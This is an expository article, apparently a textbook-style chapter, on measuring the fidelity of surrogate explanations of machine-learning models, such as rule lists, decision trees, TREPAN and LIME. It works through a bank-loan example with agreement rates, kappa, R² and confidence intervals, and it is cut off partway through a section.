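# Fidelity as a measure of explanation quality, and why explainability has no agreed quantitative definition

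## What is measured: explanations, surrogates and fidelity

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. One of its oldest methods keeps the complex model and builds a second, simpler model that imitates it, in the hope that a person who reads the simple model will learn how the complex one behaves. Fidelity is the degree to which the simple model agrees with the complex one. It is the most widely computed measure of explanation quality, and computing it requires no human participants. Researchers use other means to judge whether people can understand the explanation, and they have not agreed on one number that covers both fidelity and understandability.

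### A loan network and a list of five rules

Suppose a bank has trained a neural network on its past loans to take an applicant's financial record and return "approve" or "refuse". A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone at the bank can print out the weights, but a loan officer can't find the reason for a refusal by reading thousands of numbers. The network is the original model, meaning the model that needs explaining. Writers often call such a model a black box.

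An analyst now produces a list, which the reader follows from the top until a rule applies:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if yearly income is above $40,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for five years or more, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

The list is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the original. A decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) or a linear formula (a weighted sum of the applicant's features) could also serve as a surrogate.

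Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, describe a short procedure for making a surrogate. They train the network on labelled examples, run the training inputs through it again, record its outputs, and fit a decision tree to those inputs and outputs. The last step does not use the true labels, because the tree has to learn what the network does, including its mistakes. The procedure also does not require looking inside the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, use the field's term "pedagogical" for methods of this sort, and "decompositional" for methods that extract rules from the individual units inside a network and then combine them.

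The five rules are a global explanation because they cover every possible applicant. A local explanation covers one prediction or its immediate surroundings, and a customer whom the bank has just turned down mostly wants this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as an example of local explanation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding and the search for bias, while local ones suit the justification of a particular decision. The bank can also use the rule list to explain one decision by pointing to the rule that applied, but that rule is the surrogate's reason, and the surrogate may not match the network on this customer.

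### Five applicants, two scores

Suppose the analyst goes back to five people the bank did lend to. The right decision for each is known, since the bank should have approved those who repaid and refused those who defaulted.

| Applicant | Record | Network | Rule list | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no missed payments, debts 20% of income, income $55,000 | approve | approve (rule 3) | repaid |
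| Ben | one missed payment | refuse | refuse (rule 1) | defaulted |
| Carla | no missed payments, debts 60% of income, income $70,000 | approve | refuse (rule 2) | defaulted |
| David | no missed payments, debts 30% of income, income $30,000, two years in job | approve | refuse (rule 5) | repaid |
| Eva | no missed payments, debts 25% of income, income $32,000, nine years in job | approve | approve (rule 4) | repaid |

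Accuracy is agreement with the true answers. The network is right about everyone except Carla and the rule list about everyone except David, so each has an accuracy of 80%. Fidelity is agreement between the network and the rule list (the third and fourth columns), regardless of the true answers in the last column. They agree on Ana, Ben and Eva, so the rule list's fidelity is 60%. If Ana and Eva had defaulted instead, both accuracies would drop to 40% and the fidelity would still be 60%.

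Equal accuracy does not establish high fidelity, but accuracy and fidelity do constrain each other. If the network is right on a share *a* of the inputs and the surrogate is right on a share *b*, they must agree wherever both are right and disagree wherever exactly one is. Fidelity therefore lies between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. For two models with 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and in the example of the five applicants it is 60%.

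Researchers nonetheless infer fidelity from accuracy. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, extracted rules from networks that predicted whether car advertising would have a good week. Under the heading of fidelity, they reported that the rules performed very similarly to the networks. On one of their two outcome measures, average accuracy over four car brands was close, at 82% for the networks and 85% for the rules. For Hyundai, however, the network was right 74% of the time and the rules 94%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the test weeks. More recently, *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a system that turns deep networks into logic rules, says that the rules' higher accuracy than rival methods demonstrates high fidelity. Its networks scored above 95% and its best rule sets 94%. If both figures come from the same test cases, fidelity is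 between 89% and 99%. That may well be high, but counting the agreements directly would have given the exact figure.

A surrogate's accuracy is guaranteed to match the network's only when its fidelity is 100%. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that decomposes a network completely into rules, so the full list always gives the network's answer and has the same accuracy. A shorter list, made from a subset of those rules, is easier to read, but its fidelity is below 100% and its accuracy is slightly lower than the network's.

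Carla's case shows that an analyst cannot always improve both fidelity and accuracy. Changing the rules to approve her would raise fidelity but lower accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and attributed it to confusing two purposes. Zhou advises pursuing only accuracy when the goal is a readable model to replace the network, and only fidelity when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees that there is no coherent compromise, and adds that a surrogate more accurate than its original is a bad result for the second purpose because it may hide the original's limitations. The bank's list hides one such limitation. Its network lends to a high earner with heavy debts, but a manager who read only rule 2 would believe that it never does.

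### The four criteria of 1995

The vocabulary comes largely from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They argued that neural networks would not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation, and they proposed a scheme for classifying the methods that might provide it. The scheme includes four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

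Hardly anyone disputes the formulas for accuracy and fidelity in classification. Zhou restates both as percentages of test examples, as with the five applicants. Zhou describes extracted rules as consistent if those from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. Schaaf and colleagues measured this as the share of test examples on which the trees from all the sessions agree. The bank could retrain its network several times from different random starting weights, extract a list each time, and count the applicants whom every list classifies the same way.

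A low count would be hard to interpret, though, because the extraction method might be unstable or the retrained networks might really differ. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation measures for explainable AI, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) take the 1995 criterion to require equivalent results under repetition. They do not require different models to receive the same explanation, because two models can reach the same predictions by different reasoning. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines a set of rules as consistent if some network could satisfy all of them at once. The bank's list passes this test without any retraining, but a list would fail if two of its rules gave opposite answers for the same applicant.

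Comprehensibility has no formula of its own, so researchers compute a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Zhou gives the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Schaaf and colleagues used the average number of questions an input passes through in the tree, and also judged the trees by eye.

Craven and Shavlik drew up a different list of five criteria, which Johansson and colleagues adopted. They kept accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility, left out consistency, and added scalability (whether the method still works on large networks) and generality (whether it works without a special kind of network or training). Both additions describe the extraction method more than any particular explanation.

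### A definition for fidelity and none for explainability

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, define fidelity as the surrogate's accuracy measured against the original model's outputs rather than the true answers. They say that a model presented as explainable also needs some way to quantify its explainability, but that explainability is subjective and "there does not appear to be a consensus on how to quantify it". The competing approaches they name are counting the extracted rules and assessing how people respond to the rules or interact with them.

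Their own results show how little can be inferred from either kind of number about the other. ERIC extracts logic programs from image-recognition networks. On one task, telling desert roads, driveways and forest roads apart, the network classified 90.2% of test images correctly and the extracted program 81.6%. Those accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from about 72% to 91%. The program had 31 rules with 171 conditions between them. Nobody can tell from the percentages whether a road engineer could follow 171 conditions, or from the number of conditions how often the program's classifications differ from the network's.

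Researchers had proposed many more measures by 2025. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January of that year and found 362 publications that each proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. They sorted the measures, all of which can be calculated without human subjects, into 41 groups and concluded that researchers still lack consensus on when and how to apply them. Few of the measures have a threshold for what counts as good.

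The review finds no accepted way to quantify fidelity either, although Townsend and colleagues defined it in one sentence in 2020. Much of the difference is in scope. Townsend and colleagues meant the fidelity of a surrogate, whose outputs an evaluator can compare with the network's. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for how well any explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and many popular explanations produce no outputs to compare. A feature attribution, for instance, gives each input feature a number for its influence on one prediction, such as +0.4 for income and −0.7 for debts, but makes no prediction of its own. Many authors treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, but it helps to keep "faithfulness" for explanations without comparable outputs and "fidelity" for the agreement of a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. The 2020 definition still holds in this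 narrower sense. There are many methods for measuring fidelity in the wider sense; 18 of the 41 groups bear on it, and 3 more do so in part.

### Formulas, volunteers and real users

Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations into three kinds, and most later reviews adopt this division in some form. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. The bank's fidelity score is one example, and the number of rules in its list, five, is another. Human-grounded evaluation asks real people to do a simplified task. The bank could give volunteers the list and an applicant's record and ask them to predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the task it is meant to support. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a collection of loan-discrimination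 cases in which a system's explanations have to help a lawyer reach a decision, and they want the benefit compared with that of explanations written by humans.

Cost rises steeply along this scale, which largely explains why formulas are popular. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formulas mainly when experiments with people have already shown that the type of model is understandable, when a method is immature, or when human trials would be unethical. This condition matters much more for comprehensibility than for fidelity, because fidelity is a relation between two programs that a formula can capture fully once someone has chosen the inputs. Comprehensibility also depends on the reader, so a formula for it rests on an assumption about readers that somebody has to test.

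An evaluator at the bank would usually start by deciding whether she is explaining the whole network or the decision about Carla, because that determines whether to compare the two models on, say, a year's worth of applicants or slightly altered copies of Carla's record. If the explanation makes no predictions, she needs a test of faithfulness instead of a fidelity score. Once she has a score, she should find out which applicants the two models disagree on, since two lists with the same percentage can disagree with the network about very different people. She then has to choose whether to measure readability by counting rules or by recruiting readers. A longer list will often agree with the network more but be harder to follow, so she must also decide how much agreement to give up for a list that people can use. The right balance will be different for a regulator with a month to look for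 discrimination than for a clerk who has Carla on the phone.

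## Measuring the fidelity of a surrogate for the whole model

To measure how faithful a surrogate is to the bank's whole network, an analyst first labels applicants with the network's outputs and fits the surrogate to those labels, as before. She then compares the two models on applicants she kept out of the fitting. She needs these new applicants because a decision tree with enough branches can memorise the network's outputs on the training inputs and still differ from it on new ones. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, warn that high fidelity on training data does not guarantee high fidelity on unseen data.

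*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) finds that rules fitted to the original model's decisions agree with that model better than rules fitted to the true labels.

The score applies to the evaluation distribution, the population of inputs from which the held-out ones come, and may not carry over to other inputs. *AtomEx* (2026) describes scorecards with whole-number points that serve as surrogates for image-recognition networks. In one version, the scorecards for "beagle" and "school bus" had fidelities of 98.7% and 98.9%. But when the researchers edited the images, the scorecards reproduced only 12% of the resulting changes in the network's decisions.

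Most evaluators measure agreement on a sample of inputs, but researchers can sometimes guarantee agreement on every possible input, which is a much stronger property. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer for random forests and boosted ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Their method compiles any such model into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output, though that tree may still be too large to read. Checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

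### Agreement when one answer is rare

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the percentage already worked out for the five applicants. This rate is misleading when the original model gives one answer most of the time.

Suppose the bank holds out 1,000 applicants, of whom the network approves 950 and refuses 50. One surrogate approves everybody. Another refuses 40 of the 50 applicants the network refuses and 60 of the 950 the network approves.

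| | Approves everybody | Refuses 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement on the network's 950 approvals | 100% | 93.7% |
| Agreement on the network's 50 refusals | 0% | 80% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 86.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

The surrogate that never refuses anyone has the highest agreement rate, but it is useless to a customer who wants to know why the network refused her.

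Per-class agreement exposes the problem. The analyst takes the inputs to which the original model gave a particular answer and computes the share on which the surrogate gave the same answer. The average over the classes is called balanced agreement. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists per-class fidelity as a remedy for imbalanced data. (An analyst can split the score by demographic group in the same way.)

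Per-class agreement can also make a surrogate seem more faithful than it is. The second surrogate refuses 80% of the applicants the network refuses, a figure called recall. But it refuses 100 applicants in all, and the network approves 60 of them. A manager who assumes that the network follows the surrogate's refusal rules will be wrong about most of the people those rules cover. The analyst has to compute precision to detect this. Precision is the percentage of applicants refused by the surrogate whom the network also refuses, which here is 40%.

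*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports agreement, precision, recall and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), treating the original model's output as the true answer. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) defines fidelity as F1 for two-class tasks. F1 depends on which answer the analyst treats as positive. If it is "refuse", the bank's second surrogate scores 0.53 and the one that approves everybody scores 0. If it is "approve", they score 0.96 and 0.97, so the useless surrogate again scores higher.

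Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the surrogate assigned the same numbers of approvals and refusals at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the surrogate that approves everybody, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. The other surrogate approves 90% of applicants, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5.

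Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the mix of inputs. If the network had approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants and refused 500, and the second surrogate had still agreed with it at the same rate within each class, the surrogate's kappa would be 0.74 instead of 0.5. An analyst who compares kappas from two populations therefore can't attribute any difference to the surrogates alone.

Plain agreement remains a common measure. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its rules reached 90.7% fidelity on the Cora dataset, against 78.6% for a rival method, and 99.9% on PubMed, against 69.7%. Rules with 99.9% fidelity can hardly disagree with the model on much of any class, but rules with 90.7% fidelity could, so a reader would also want the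 per-class figures for Cora.

### Agreement between numbers

Many models return a number instead of a class. The bank's network might return the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank would then approve anyone above 50%. For such models, the analyst can average the squared difference between the two models' outputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures disagreement this way and requires the evaluator to state the distribution of inputs behind the average. A lower squared error means better agreement, but *ExplainReduce* (2025) calls the error itself "fidelity", so in that paper a surrogate with lower fidelity is better.

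A squared error is hard to judge without knowing how much the original model's outputs vary. The measure R² divides by that variation:

R² = 1 − Σ(*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² / Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²

where *m*ᵢ is the original model's output on input *i*, *s*ᵢ is the surrogate's, and *m̄* is the average of the original model's outputs. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always returns the average has an R² of 0.

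Dividing the squared error by the variance of the network's probabilities, as R² does, can also mislead. Suppose a surrogate's probabilities are always 10 percentage points below the network's. R² is a respectable 0.88 if the network's probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but −2 if they are spread evenly from 80% to 100%. The Pearson correlation, another common choice, is 1 in both cases because a constant offset doesn't affect it. Yet in the first case, if approval requires a probability of at least 50%, the surrogate would refuse everyone to whom the network gives a probability between 50% and 60%.

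Relative errors have a different weakness, because they give the same gap more weight when the outputs are small. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each difference between the network's output and the surrogate's by the larger of their absolute values, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. If the network returns 1% and the surrogate 2%, the error is 50%, but if they return 51% and 52%, it is about 2%. The measure suits a bank that cares about ratios between small risks, but not one that cares only whether a risk is above or below 50%.

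Reporting an absolute difference alongside R² helps, as an evaluation of medical models shows. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 8 models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 copies with planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra queried each of the 32 models and wrote a formula to imitate it. On patients who entered the trial later than those in the training data, these formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula of the kind an analyst might fit.

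For the neural networks among the 32, the mean R² was 0.941 and the mean absolute difference was 0.269 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome). If the network gives a patient a 50% risk, a difference of that size moves the risk to about 57% or 43%. A doctor might care about that 7-point difference even though an R² of 0.941 is close to 1.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, combined several measures into one standard. They studied models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training, and they looked for a simple rule that would reproduce each model's predictions. They called a rule faithful if it met four conditions:

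- its probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.85 or more;
- its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its classifications agreed with the model's at a kappa of 0.8 or more;
- it survived an intervention that kept only the parts of the model that the rule named.

For the model TabPFNv2, the rule was a weighted vote among the labelled rows, and it met the whole standard on 40 of 49 datasets. A similar rule for another model, Mitra, correlated just as well with its model, at 0.89 on average, but Biloš and colleagues ruled it out because its average accuracy was 4.5 points too low. Yet in their table of averages, the TabPFNv2 rule is 5.0 points less accurate than its model. Counting the datasets that meet the standard can therefore lead to a different verdict from averaging over all of them. Biloš and colleagues describe their cut-offs as conventional, and report that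 small changes to those for correlation and accuracy altered the outcome on only a few datasets.

### TREPAN

The three-step procedure was already in use in 1995, when Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN grows a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and its main innovation was to query the network while growing the tree.

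Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data because each question divides the examples between its branches, so the lower questions are chosen using only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating more inputs. Suppose it has to choose a question for applicants who have missed no payments and whose debts exceed half their income. It generates random applicants who satisfy both conditions, has the network classify them, and adds them to the real ones until it has enough, which was at least 1,000 in the experiments. It draws each feature separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some generated applicants will combine features that rarely occur together, such as an age of 19 and twenty years in the same job.

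TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree. For each unfinished branch it computes

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. It then extends the branch with the highest value. A branch that receives 40% of applicants and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives only 10% but agrees on 70% scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN extends it first. The product is the share of all inputs on which the branch currently disagrees with the network, and so the most that further growth there could add to overall fidelity.

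The questions can take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". For the bank, one might be whether at least two of these conditions hold: a missed payment, debts above half of income, and less than two years in the job. TREPAN stops extending a branch once the network's output is very likely to be the same for nearly all inputs that reach it. It stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions to keep the trees readable.

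They tested it on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples and compared the trees with those built by C4.5, a standard method that learns from the true answers.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
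|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the trees TREPAN learned from the networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Craven and Shavlik concluded that the TREPAN trees were close approximations of the networks. That conclusion is fair for heart disease and voting, but on promoters the tree's predictions differed from the network's on one example in seven, and they matched the true answers more often than they matched the network's.

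TREPAN needs only the original model's outputs, so it also works on models other than single neural networks. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied it to groups of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled elevators.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Just as the accuracies of two models limit their fidelity, the network's accuracy *a* and the tree's fidelity φ together limit the tree's accuracy *b*. In a two-class task, the tree is right when its prediction matches a correct prediction by the network or differs from an incorrect one.

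Let *t* be the share of inputs on which the network is right and the tree agrees. The network is also right on a further share, *a* − *t*, where the tree disagrees. Since the two models disagree on 1 − φ of the inputs in total, the tree must disagree with a mistaken network on 1 − φ − (*a* − *t*). Adding the two ways of being right gives

*b* = 2*t* + 1 − *a* − φ

The share *t* can't be larger than *a* or φ. Nor can it be smaller than *a* + φ − 1, because two shares that add up to more than the whole must overlap by the excess. Putting these extremes into the equation gives, whenever *a* + φ is at least 1,

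*a* + φ − 1 ≤ *b* ≤ 1 − |*a* − φ|

For the heart data, *a* is 0.845 and φ is 0.941, so the tree's accuracy has to lie between 0.786 and 0.904. Craven and Shavlik reported 0.818. (With more than two classes both limits still hold, but the equation for *b* doesn't, because two models that disagree can both be wrong.)

The same equation can use all three figures to calculate the share of the network's mistakes that the tree copies, which fidelity alone does not show. The tree reproduced about 90% of the mistakes on the heart data and about 83% on voting, but only 58% on protein coding and 40% on promoters. Someone who studied the promoter tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them, even though the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of examples. Errors are rare in an accurate network, so a surrogate can fail to reproduce many of them and still have high fidelity.

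A surrogate with high fidelity may not preserve what made the network worth using. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and a simple linear model, trained on the true answers, is 89% accurate. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 97% of inputs, and so has 97% fidelity, could have any accuracy from 87% to 93%, so it might do worse than the linear model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar problem with numerical outputs, using linear surrogates fitted to neural networks and measuring fidelity by R². In several cases, a surrogate with high fidelity predicted the true values less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had captured most of the networks' behaviour but not the part that made the networks better predictors than the linear models.

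A surrogate can also be more accurate than its network. *NeuroRule* (2026) distils networks into rules and judges the rules by their accuracy on medical data. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on inputs like the training data, but they were more accurate on inputs unlike it. The paper takes this higher accuracy as a sign that the rules had learned the underlying principles. By Zhou's distinction, it is a reason to use the rules as a replacement for the network, but not as an explanation of it.

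### How certain the score is

A fidelity score from a small sample can be far from the surrogate's true fidelity. The five rules in the bank's original list agreed with the network on three of five applicants. Using the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, the 95% range for the list's true fidelity is 23% to 88%. The range for TREPAN's 94.1% on the heart data is about 91% to 96%, treating the 303 patients as one sample. The range for its 92.4% on protein coding, with 20,000 examples, is less than one percentage point wide.

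Fidelity on a rare class is harder to estimate precisely because the sample contains few such cases. In the bank's sample of 1,000 applicants, the network refused only 50, and the second surrogate also refused 40 of those. The 95% range for its agreement on refusals runs from about 67% to 89%. An analyst who cares mainly about refusals should collect more of them rather than enlarge the whole sample.

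The Wilson interval treats the two models as fixed and only the test inputs as random. Retraining the network and the surrogate on a different part of the data would also change the score. The 2017 study *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* deals with this by repeating the whole procedure on 20 random splits of the data and reporting the median.

The stroke evaluation shows how much the choice of models matters. The language model's formulas had a mean R² 0.017 higher than the analyst's. When Liu and Yang resampled the language model's three attempts at each of the 32 models, the 95% interval for this advantage was 0.016 to 0.018. When they resampled the models themselves, it was 0.012 to 0.022, five times as wide. The narrow interval applies only to these 32 models, so the wide one is the right one for predicting the advantage on other clinical models.

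Some original models are partly random. A large language model may approve an applicant on one run and refuse the same applicant on the next, so no surrogate could agree with it every time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore runs the original model again on the same information and measures how often it repeats its decision. Fidelity is then the surrogate's balanced agreement with the model divided by the model's balanced agreement with itself. The 95% intervals for this ratio were 96.2% to 97.9% in one condition and 90.1% to 94.3% in another.

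Such a ratio can exceed 100%, so it needs careful reading. If a model approves a certain applicant on 90% of runs, two of its runs agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A surrogate that always approves this applicant agrees with the model 90% of the time, more often than the model agrees with itself. But the surrogate does not show that the model refuses the same applicant on one run in ten.

### A fidelity estimate for each part of the tree

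A single fidelity score is an average, and a tree may imitate the network almost perfectly for some applicants and hardly better than chance for others. Every applicant ends up in one of the tree's leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. The analyst could therefore measure fidelity separately for each leaf by counting how many of the training applicants in it received the same answer from the network.

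These counts are too optimistic because the tree-growing method chose its questions to make them high. A leaf with five training applicants, all of whom the network refused, would get an estimated fidelity of 100%. In a 2022 study, Johansson and colleagues extracted trees from neural networks on 25 public datasets and found that estimated fidelity exceeded actual fidelity by an average of 6 percentage points. On the worst dataset, which concerns sonar signals, the estimate was about 91%, but actual fidelity was 71.5%.

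To correct the estimates, they set aside a third of the training data, which neither the network nor the tree learns from. The correction, called Venn-Abers prediction, is based on how often the network gave a certain answer to set-aside inputs with similar estimates. For a new input, they do the calculation twice, once as if the network had given that answer to the new input and once as if it hadn't. The two results are the ends of an interval. The interval is narrow if there are many similar inputs, because one more makes little difference, and wide if there are few.

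One of Johansson and colleagues' trees imitates a network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. One leaf has a single condition (a low value on a scale related to how the molecule dissolves in water) and predicts no blocking, with a fidelity between 96% and 100%. Another leaf, which they label "indecisive", has a fidelity interval from 45% to 66%. A chemist can rely on the tree's account of the network at the first leaf but should disregard it at the second. She could not have learned which molecules the tree explains well from the overall accuracy of the tree (71.8%) or the network (76.4%).

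Across the 25 datasets, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 6 points to slightly below zero. On every dataset, the observed fidelity fell inside the average interval. The trees' mean fidelity was about 88% both with and without the correction. Setting data aside lowered the networks' mean accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%.

Each interval describes a whole leaf, which may hold hundreds of applicants, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they write that a user would know exactly how well the tree approximates the network "for every instance". If Carla's leaf has a fidelity of 95%, the tree and the network still give different predictions for one in twenty applicants there, and she may be one of them. The guarantee also assumes that new applicants resemble those the analyst set aside. To find out how the network behaves near Carla's record, an analyst has to compare the two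 models on inputs close to hers.

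## Measuring fidelity around a single prediction

The bank's network approved Carla even though her debts are 60% of her income. To explain that decision, an analyst can fit a surrogate to the network's outputs only for applicants much like Carla. This surrogate can be simpler than one for the whole network, because a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. But it is harder to score, because few of the held-out applicants the analyst would use to test a global surrogate will closely resemble Carla. The analyst therefore usually invents similar applicants, and the fidelity score depends on how the analyst invents them.

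### How LIME builds a local surrogate

The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Applied to Carla, it has four steps:

1. Make several thousand perturbations, which are altered copies of her record, for example with lower debts or a higher income.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the probability it returns.
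3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from Carla's real record.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted copies, usually a linear formula with only a few features.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For text and images, the formula uses a simplified description of the input. A text is described by which words are present, and an image by which patches are visible and which LIME has greyed out.

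LIME chooses the surrogate ξ(*x*) for an input *x* by solving

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the original model, *G* is the family of simple models under consideration, and *g* is one of them. The expression selects the *g* with the smallest sum of two terms. The first, *L*, is the fidelity loss, which grows as *g* disagrees with *f* near *x*. The second, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version, the fidelity loss is a weighted sum of squared differences over the copies *z*:

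*L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

π*ₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *z*′ is the simplified description of *z*, *D* is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, a copy at twice that distance 0.02, and a copy at three times that distance 0.0001.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to zero for a formula with at most *K* features and to infinity for any longer one. A softer penalty would increase with each extra feature, and someone would have to choose by how much. Finding the best *K* features exactly takes too long, so LIME first selects them with Lasso, a regression method that drives most coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares.

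No linear formula will be faithful if the original model is strongly curved even close to the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation on the perturbed copies and showing the estimate to the user. In a separate check, they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that the important features were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This check requires an original model simple enough that its important features can be read from it directly. It also tests whether the explanation includes those features, not whether the formula's outputs agree with the model's.

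### Two formulas for Carla

Suppose the analyst varies only Carla's debts, and the network returns the repayment probabilities in the table below. The analyst considers two linear formulas. The steep one subtracts 2.8 percentage points for each extra point of debt, and the gentle one subtracts 1.

| Debts (% of income) | Network | Steep formula | Gentle formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
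| 50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 60 (Carla) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 65 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| **Mean squared difference, 55 to 65** | | 0 | 0.0054 |
| **Mean squared difference, all rows** | | 0.0399 | 0.0041 |

On the three records closest to Carla's, the steep formula matches the network exactly. On all seven, its error is nearly ten times that of the gentle formula, and it returns an impossible probability of 1.16. Both scores are correct. To find out what would happen if her debt rose slightly, to 65%, Carla needs the steep formula. Like the network, it puts her below the bank's 50% threshold, whereas the gentle formula keeps her above it.

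A local fidelity score therefore has no meaning until the evaluator states the evaluation distribution. In Christopher Burger's notation in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, the average squared difference between a surrogate *g* and a model *f*, or fidelity loss, is

*D*_μ(*g*, *f*) = E[(*g*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²], with *X* drawn from μ

where E denotes the average and μ is the evaluation distribution. Burger separates μ from *Q*, the fitting distribution, which supplies the inputs used to build the surrogate. The analyst could fit a formula to invented copies of Carla's record and score it on real applicants who resemble her.

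For probabilities, the squared difference used as the fidelity loss is also the extra forecasting error to expect from using the surrogate instead of the network, if the network's probabilities are true. The error here is the Brier score, which forecasters often use: the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the network gives an applicant a probability of 0.60, which is the true probability, and the surrogate gives 0.50. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.25, and the difference of 0.01 equals (0.60 − 0.50)².

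Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate's loss with that of a reference predictor *r*, on the same inputs:

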